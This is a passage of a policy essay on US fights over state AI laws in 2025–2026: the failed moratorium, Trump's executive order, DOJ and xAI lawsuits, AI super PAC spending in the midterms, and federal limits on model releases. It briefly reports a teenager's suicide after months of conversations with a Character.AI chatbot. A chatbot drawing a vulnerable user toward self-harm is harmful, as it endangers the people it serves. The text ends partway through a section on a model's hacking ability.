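In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a short clause to a budget bill of about 1,000 pages. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology, but it set no federal rules to replace the laws it blocked. It would have suspended Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were still bills, would have been unenforceable if passed.

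The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it. Her vote alone would have defeated it. Culpepper's argument about quiet politics fits this stage well, since the clause passed the House before most people had heard of it.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but senators can strike out any provision whose effect on the budget is incidental to its real purpose. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. The government was distributing $42 billion to the states through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD). Cruz's final version applied the moratorium to states that took a share of an extra $500 million. Split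 evenly, that is $10 million a state, which California could easily have refused. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording could still endanger a state's share of the original $42 billion.

The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to keep the moratorium. Anthropic lobbied against it, and Dario Amodei wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

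Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected because her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. But an exempt law still couldn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Almost any law about chatbots burdens AI companies, so child-safety groups thought the exemption would protect very few laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June.

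Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the clause, only four Republicans had to join them to remove it. Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Rick Scott had all objected publicly.

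### The defence bill

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November Republicans were "again shopping language" to block the enforcement of state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, the NDAA, and Trump publicly asked Congress to do so. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose it. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill wasn't the right place, and the text that negotiators released that week did not preempt state AI laws.

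The same negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act that week, so the White House got its way on chips but not on state laws in the same defence bill. Public attention may explain some of the difference, since far more people had heard of the moratorium than of chip backlogs. Procedure probably explains more, because a president's support helps a company much more when it wants Congress to do nothing. Nvidia only needed negotiators to leave the GAIN AI Act out, whereas supporters of preemption needed them to add it to the bill, which would then have needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

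### The case against fifty sets of rules

The companies' best argument is that keeping up with many different AI laws is a burden on small firms. Suppose a company with ten employees sells software that ranks job applicants. New York City requires an independent bias audit of such tools every year. Illinois requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in hiring, and makes them liable if it discriminates. Colorado's original law would have added risk-management programmes and impact assessments, with its own definitions of "developer" and "deployer". None of these rules is outrageous, but the company has to pay a lawyer to read them all, and to do so again whenever a legislature amends one.

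The National Conference of State Legislatures found that every state considered AI legislation in 2025, and legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills. A company has to follow any bill that might pass, even one that will probably fail, often in legislatures that meet for only a few months and move quickly.

Another objection is democratic, because people in other states can't vote out the Californian legislators whose rules affect them. About one American in nine lives in California, but a Californian rule on how to train a model applies in practice to everyone who uses the model, because a developer won't train a second one for the other 49 states. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories whose understanding of the gravest risks no state office can match.

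Evidence on the cost of differing state laws comes mostly from privacy law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with technology companies among its funders, estimated in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) that 50 state privacy laws would cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year outside their home states. The estimate assumes that every state passes such a law, but by 2025 only about 20 had, and many of those had copied one another's laws, which reduces the cost of complying with each new one.

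AI laws are following a similar course so far. About 100 of the 1,000 or so bills in 2025 became law, and many of those deal with deepfakes or with how state agencies use AI. Very few apply to frontier developers, and New York rewrote its law largely to match California's. The patchwork is a real problem for the firm with the hiring tool, but much less of one for OpenAI or Google, whose lobbyists have used the patchwork argument most.

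A single federal standard would solve the problem for both. But the 2025 moratorium offered no standard, so many people who would accept preemption in exchange for a decent federal law saw no reason to give up the state laws.

### The states' case, and why Republicans split

Forty attorneys general, again from both parties, told Congress in a May 2025 letter that the moratorium would leave Americans without protection. They pointed to state laws on explicit deepfakes, deceptive election material and algorithms that set rents. In June, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, praised the rest of Trump's budget bill and asked Congress to remove the moratorium.

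Child-safety groups had the most effective witnesses. Megan Garcia campaigned against preemption after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Parents like her argued that Congress had held hearings on social media for years and passed very little. If it did the same with AI, they said, a moratorium meant to make room for a federal law would leave a ten-year gap in regulation.

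Cruz compared his plan with a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access, and credited that kind of restraint for America's lead in the internet economy. The 1998 law initially lasted three years and dealt only with taxes. Republicans who agreed with him tended to worry about growth and China. Hawley and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, drew the opposite lesson from the same history, that Congress had regulated internet companies too lightly and the companies had used their freedom to censor conservatives and addict children. Governors wanted to keep their own powers. Ron DeSantis of Florida wanted an AI law of his own and said in December that an executive order couldn't stop him.

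Democrats were nearly united against preemption, so a modest Republican split was enough to defeat it twice. Most of the Republican dissenters had little interest in frontier safety. Concern for Tennessee's musicians probably did as much to preserve SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, as support for the law itself.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December. It says that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win a race with adversaries. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and tells officials to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress passes such a standard.

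| Instruction | Deadline | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Set up on time; the department joined a case in Colorado and backed one in Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| No leftover broadband money for states on the list | 11 March 2026 | "No final decision" by the end of June |
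| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the list |

The order also called for a draft law that would preempt state rules but exempt those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. These exemptions address several objections that had defeated the first two attempts. But they limit only what the White House may recommend to Congress and don't bind the task force. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

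### Why the order can't override a state law

Headlines reported that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws* (2025) correctly called that a failure of basic civics. The Constitution makes itself, treaties and the laws Congress passes supreme over state law. An executive order, by contrast, is an instruction to the president's own staff. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that even a presidential memorandum meant to carry out a treaty obligation couldn't force Texas courts to reopen a murder case.

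Federal agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with power Congress has given them. The president can also ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional, and the first ground the order suggests is interstate commerce. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts nearly always strike down state laws that favour local businesses over outsiders, but they strike down a law that treats both alike only if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

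SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, so a challenger would have to show that it places an excessive burden on interstate commerce. That became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The court let the ban stand and refused to treat a law as invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

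A company could reply that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Iowa, whereas a frontier model costs too much to train twice. This argument would be strong against a law that controlled how developers train models or when they may release them, as SB 1047 would have, but it is weak against a duty to publish a safety framework, because a developer can write one framework and use it everywhere. Governors had therefore already removed most of the provisions that are vulnerable under this doctrine.

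Disclosure laws may be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The order directs the Commerce Department to list laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to report information. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Requiring developers to disclose a safety framework is less political, but it is the same kind of requirement.

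### Colorado and Minnesota

Trump's order names only one state law, Colorado's, which required companies to take care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending didn't discriminate. The law didn't deal with catastrophic risk. The order said it might force models to "produce false results". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the original law didn't expressly require that.

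Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April 2026. It argued that the law was too vague and would make its chatbot, Grok, promote the state's views on racial justice, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It argued that the law was itself discriminatory because it exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, describes this as a claim under the Equal Protection Clause. In its first big case, the department relied on a culture-war argument that would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which have no such exception.

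No judge has ruled on the merits of xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law. Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that on the afternoon the Justice Department asked to join the suit, Colorado's attorney general and xAI asked the court to approve a halt to enforcement, and the judge agreed within hours. The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one.

Colorado had been trying to get out of its own law for two years, so replacing it was less of a victory for xAI and the administration than it looks. Governor Jared Polis expressed misgivings when he signed the law in 2024. At a special session in 2025, months before Trump's order, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the law to June 2026. Polis then convened companies, hospitals, school districts and consumer advocates to negotiate a replacement. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its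 AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the federal order and the lawsuit as a backdrop to those talks. The order and the lawsuit probably sped up the result and weakened the consumer advocates' position.

Minnesota banned AI tools that produce realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban and found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state" (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI has appealed.

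AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and on the lack of irreparable harm, so the free-speech question remains open. The case was a strange political choice for the administration. Some Republicans had voted down the moratorium to protect children, and the Justice Department was now arguing against a ban on fake nude pictures.

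The department isn't known to have challenged California's or New York's frontier law. In November it created a second group to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### Broadband money and federal agencies

The funding threat is potentially the order's most powerful tool, because about $21 billion of the broadband programme remains after the first round of state plans. Officials have been slow to use it. At a hearing in June, Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, said she had made "no final decision" about withholding money over AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, a Democrat from California, replied that Congress had set no such condition when it provided the money. The lack of a condition from Congress is also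 the main legal problem, since conditions on grants to states have to come from Congress. The order requires this one only as far as federal law allows.

In September Roth's agency opened a new round for homes still without broadband and left other uses to later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). States were still waiting for that guidance at the end of the month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay is also a threat, because a state that doesn't know the rules may hesitate to pass a law that could cost it money. But rural states would lose a lot from any cut, and many of their senators are Republicans who have spent months demanding the funds.

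The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its proposed policy statement, which wouldn't bind courts, a company could be acting deceptively if it steers a model's answers towards undisclosed aims that users wouldn't expect, such as an ideology. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) traces the proposal to the order's instruction to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. Stateline pointed out that Colorado had repealed the provision the commission had in mind by the time of the proposal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state laws and hadn't shown how obeying one could deceive anybody (EPIC, 2026).

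The order has also worked through persuasion. In February 2026, White House staff told Utah's legislature that a Republican's bill requiring safety and child-protection plans from frontier developers was "unfixable", and the bill died that session. It's hard to say how many other bills were dropped before reaching that stage. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), so the order evidently didn't deter legislators much in most places.

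### David Sacks and his investments

Each of the order's main instructions gave a role to the president's special adviser for AI and crypto, David Sacks. Sacks made his name at PayPal and founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He joined the White House in January 2025 as a special government employee, which let him stay at Craft as long as he worked for the government no more than 130 days a year.

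Federal law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver on the grounds that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their judgement. Sacks got a waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI that summer, after he and Craft had sold or begun to sell many of their holdings. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the article's suggestion of a conflict of interest, and his side said that government service had cost him money.

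Few of those companies train frontier models, so SB 53 would barely affect them. A rule on hiring or lending software, like Colorado's, would affect far more of them, and Colorado's law is the one the order criticizes by name. This suggests that Sacks's investments influenced the order, but the evidence is weak. He had argued for light regulation long before he entered the government, and Cruz, who has no comparable portfolio, led the fight for the moratorium. Sacks's background more likely left him familiar with start-ups' complaints but barely aware of those from people who had been refused loans.

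Other officials in this administration also came from AI companies or their investors. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from the data company Scale AI. People have also moved between government and the companies that favour regulation. Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, went on to work with Anthropic.

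Sacks gave up the adviser's post in March 2026, after using up the days he was allowed to serve, and became co-chairman of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Its members include Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen. The council only makes recommendations, but Sacks has continued to defend the policy publicly. When the Justice Department joined the Colorado case in April, he wrote that models shouldn't have to alter truthful output "to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

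### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

Amodei answered a week later. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a federal standard and had backed SB 53 because Congress hadn't produced one. He added that Anthropic had supported the law's exemption for smaller companies, and that it had no reason to want start-ups harmed because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that the Senate had rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

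Stigler's theory partly supports Sacks's argument. SB 53 does not keep out companies too small for it to cover, but it probably costs Anthropic's large rivals more than it costs Anthropic. Anthropic also gains customers from its reputation for safety, which a public argument with the White House may have strengthened. The company therefore does have an interest in the law, but more in burdening OpenAI and Meta than in hurting start-ups.

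The other half of the charge is weaker, because Anthropic can't be principally responsible for 1,000 bills when most of them have nothing to do with frontier models. Colorado passed its 2024 law because of worries about discrimination, Tennessee acted to protect its musicians, and Minnesota legislators wanted to stop people from making fake nude pictures of others.

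## AI money in the 2026 elections

The companies and investors that disagreed about state AI laws also funded opposing campaigns in the November 2026 congressional elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch, cited in Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. That is about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups reported spending on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. Most of the AI money went to primaries, where voters choose each party's candidate.

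### Two networks, and Meta's committees

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, about two months after the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Each has one arm that spends on Democrats and another that spends on Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without an adequate federal law |
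| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Money raised, by its own account | More than $140 million | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings | $80.8 million raised, $37.6 million spent in 50 races | About $27.6 million received by its two party arms |

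Leading the Future's FEC totals come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the same tracker, which the writer Molly White runs. They are much lower than the network's own figure, given in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), partly because the network also counts money raised by affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors. According to NOTUS, the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its super PAC reported $50.3 million to the FEC. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network has also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

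Public First's money is harder to trace because its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Anthropic disclosed its gifts, which it made on condition that the money not be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites filings showing that Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs. Other donors could have supplied all of that money, but a restricted gift still helps a campaign because it pays for work that would otherwise use up unrestricted money. Anthropic's staff also gave directly. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and that employees of Google and OpenAI gave to Public First too.

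The two networks disagree less than their advertising budgets suggest. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied opposing state laws and said the network supported New York's RAISE Act in its final, weaker form.

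Meta has spent mainly on state elections, through committees that file with state regulators and so don't appear in the $79 million. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that these committees, including Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, were prepared to spend $65 million in states including California, Illinois and Texas. Meta and Google also set up California Leads, a $10 million committee for legislative races. Spending on state races makes sense for a company that dislikes state AI laws, since they cost less than congressional races and Congress has repeatedly failed to override those laws.

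### Advertisements that leave AI out

Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Think Big and American Mission were both spending Leading the Future's money, but Think Big told Utah voters that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had fought Trump's movement, while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two arms also tailored their messages to each party in Texas, with one advertisement friendly to Trump for a Republican and another critical of him for a Democrat.

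The Gober advertisement came closest to discussing AI when it praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency committees in Illinois mostly promised Democratic voters a fight against Trump.

A committee that wants to elect a friendly legislator has reason to leave AI out, because it gains nothing by raising a subject that voters dislike or rarely think about. A victory is therefore weak evidence of what voters want done about AI. Someone who chose Gober for his loyalty to Trump hasn't expressed a view on whether Congress should override California's safety law.

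### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. The two networks share a strategist, according to Citation Needed, and both have taken money from Andreessen Horowitz. In the 2024 elections, Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter in California and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman in New York, and all three lost, according to The Argument.

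A committee using this method first raises far more money than any one race needs and publicizes it. The committee then picks an opponent of the industry and spends heavily to defeat them, usually with advertisements about other issues. It also gives modest help to friendly candidates in both parties. A committee with $100 million could spend $10 million each against only ten of the 535 voting members of Congress. But its unspent money can be as useful as the money it spends, because members don't know whom it will target and many may decide that a bill on crypto or AI isn't worth the risk.

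After 2024, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. CNBC presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending. Legislators' fear of Fairshake may have helped it pass. The election of a president who had promised to support cryptocurrency, and whose family sold it, also helped.

The threat works only if legislators believe that the money can end a career and that nobody will help the target. It also fails if the attacks make the target more popular. Leading the Future's first big attempt raised doubts about the threat on all three counts.

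### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act as a New York State Assembly member, ran in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that committees that favour AI regulation spent $19 million for him, most of it from the Public First network. With money from other groups, outside spending passed $40 million, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the year.

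Bores finished a close second on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Neither network had backed Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told both groups of AI donors, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future's target lost, and a legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill may remember that. But the group probably didn't decide the race, because Lasher had been expected to win and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Lasher's views on AI are also much the same as those of the candidate he beat, so the industry's $8 million didn't get it a friendlier vote.

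The attack may have helped Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, as saying Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin thinks a backlash raised Bores' support. That is plausible, but more than twice as much AI money was spent supporting Bores as opposing him, and the $19 million could explain much of his rise without any backlash.

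The lesson for other legislators depends on whether they would get the same help as Bores. Public First's party arms received about $27.6 million and spent roughly half of it on him, so the network couldn't have defended many more people on this scale. Leading the Future could have afforded several more attacks, but a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to target anyone else with so much negative advertising, according to a news report republished by Encode AI.

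Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that pushing for regulation without the industry would make them a target, and Public First wanted to show them that they would have support. The Bores race sent both signals, though neither was very clear.

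Successful deterrence is also hard to observe. If a legislator in Ohio read about the $8 million and decided not to write a bill, there would be no record of it. Legislators who persist are more visible. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose safety bill the White House had called unfixable, attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate, won, and said he would keep working on AI policy. His example shows that defiance needn't end a career, but not how many other legislators were deterred.

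### The general election

After the New York primary the networks became much more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

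Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The table lists the closer or better-known races in which one of the two networks had spent money. The sums come from Sataua and from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and include some spending in the primaries.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
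|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | Pete Ricketts (R), $0.3 million | Ricketts |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D), $0.3 million | Scott Singer (R), $0.9 million | Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R), $0.6 million | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R), $0.5 million | – | Don Davis (D) |
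| Colorado, 8th district | – | Against Gabe Evans (R), $0.6 million | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | – | Rhett Marques (R), $1.0 million | Shomari Figures (D) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races here, and Public First's won two of its four. Both networks lost mainly when they backed Republicans. Ricketts, one of the Republicans who won, had co-sponsored the proposal for a 30-month freeze on better chips for China, which may be why a safety network backed him. The cryptocurrency-funded Fairshake helped him far more by spending $13.5 million against his opponent.

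The industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. Darline Graham had been appointed in July to the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. She said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers" (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and attacked her for the industry's support. Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

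Republicans did badly almost everywhere, so the results alone don't show that AI money had become a liability. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the national result was a little over four points better for Democrats than public information had suggested. A poll published on 28 October had Graham and Andrews level at 48%, so a surprise of that size accounts for nearly all of Andrews's margin. It doesn't explain why a Republican was only level in South Carolina before the election, and data centres may be part of the reason. On election day, voters around the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

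### Why a high win rate proves little

By July, 25 of the 26 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won, according to CNBC, and so had 10 of Public First's 11. Committees quote figures like these to show their power. To judge them, one has to know how many of the candidates would have won without help:

expected wins = the sum of each candidate's chance of winning without the money

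Fairshake's record in 2026 makes a good example because White has sorted its races by how competitive they were. A spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. By the count in White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive, which makes 84 of 92. Suppose the favourites each had a 97% chance and the others an even one. Then

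expected wins = (74 × 0.97) + (18 × 0.50) ≈ 81

A committee whose money had no effect would therefore still have a win rate of about 88%. Fairshake won three more races than that rate predicts, but luck alone would often move the total by two or three. In the competitive races it won 56%, hardly better than a coin toss. About half of its $154.5 million in spending went to the losing side, because its largest expenditures were in close races. In one of them, it spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

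Leading the Future backed 26 candidates and 25 won, close to the 24.7 wins it should have expected if each had a 95% chance. Incumbents have about that chance in primaries, and Kovacevich says AI committees mostly support incumbents. But 95% is too high for candidates in open seats, such as Gober, and the money may have made a difference in those races. Jesse Jackson Jr. lost an Illinois primary despite $1.4 million in support.

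Experiments also suggest that money should matter more in primaries. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, about zero effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, so advertising is more likely to change votes.

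Backing safe candidates can still be worthwhile, because the committee may want a grateful incumbent more than an extra seat. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request described the visitors as campaign donors rather than just as constituents. Those donors had given far less than a super PAC spends, though they had given it directly. The experiment measured only access, so it doesn't show whether donations change votes or policy.

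### What the public wants

In polls, Americans favour AI regulation by large margins. Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, including large majorities in both parties, while 9% chose faster development.

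In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of those surveyed, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. Neither Pew's question nor Gallup's described a particular bill or its costs, and support might fall if they did. But Gallup's question did mention slower progress, the industry's main objection, and this seemed to make little difference.

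More recent polls show that the public has become uneasy about the technology itself. In March 2026, 57% of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to Rogelberg. Seven in ten Americans oppose data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

These views are widely held but not very important to most voters. Rogelberg also reports that Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had gained more importance than any other issue. A senator can vote against a safety bill that 80% of voters like and lose very few votes over it. That gives donors room to influence rules on frontier AI, which few people follow. They have much less room on data centres, which affect electricity bills and have become an issue that candidates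 know how to campaign on.

### Whether the money changed votes or bills

No member of Congress is publicly known to have changed a vote or dropped a bill because of an AI super PAC. Congress has held few votes on AI regulation that could reveal such a change. The Senate rejected the moratorium before Leading the Future existed, and Republican leaders such as Steve Scalise wanted to override state laws well before the group had spent anything.

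The RAISE Act is the most suggestive case of AI money influencing legislation. Leading the Future had already chosen Bores as its first target when Governor Hochul demanded a weaker bill in December 2025, and it then supported the weaker version. Hochul was about to run for re-election, and the money may have influenced her. But she had other reasons to want a law like California's, and the campaign against Bores was over a seat in Congress, which she did not control.

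Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman who ran for governor of Florida. According to Jenkins, Donalds nevertheless announced a federal bill to regulate data centres and signalled support for Governor DeSantis's AI bill of rights. Public First then ran advertisements praising him too, because he apparently opposed the preemption of state laws. Jon Husted, the Ohio senator whom Fairshake tried to keep in office, had welcomed data centres as lieutenant governor, but by the time of the election he was sponsoring a bill to protect households from the costs of data centres. Both politicians seem to have followed voters more than donors.

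The incoming Democratic majorities have made few collective promises about AI, but several new members have made specific ones. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. Manny Rutinel sponsored Colorado's AI law as a state legislator. Lasher has pledged to pursue much the same regulation as Bores, and Andrews promised to stand up to data centres.

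Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC in July that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". That leaves room for a bargain in which Congress overrides state laws in return for federal rules, and both networks say they could accept one on the right terms. From January 2027 Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, but they will still need Trump's signature and enough Republican support to get 60 votes in the Senate.

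## Federal control over model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its newest one. Neither company wanted this, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies control federal policy. However, some of the same companies later agreed to safety terms with the White House that burdened them very little.

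### The hacking ability of new models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, or turning them into working break-ins. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them.

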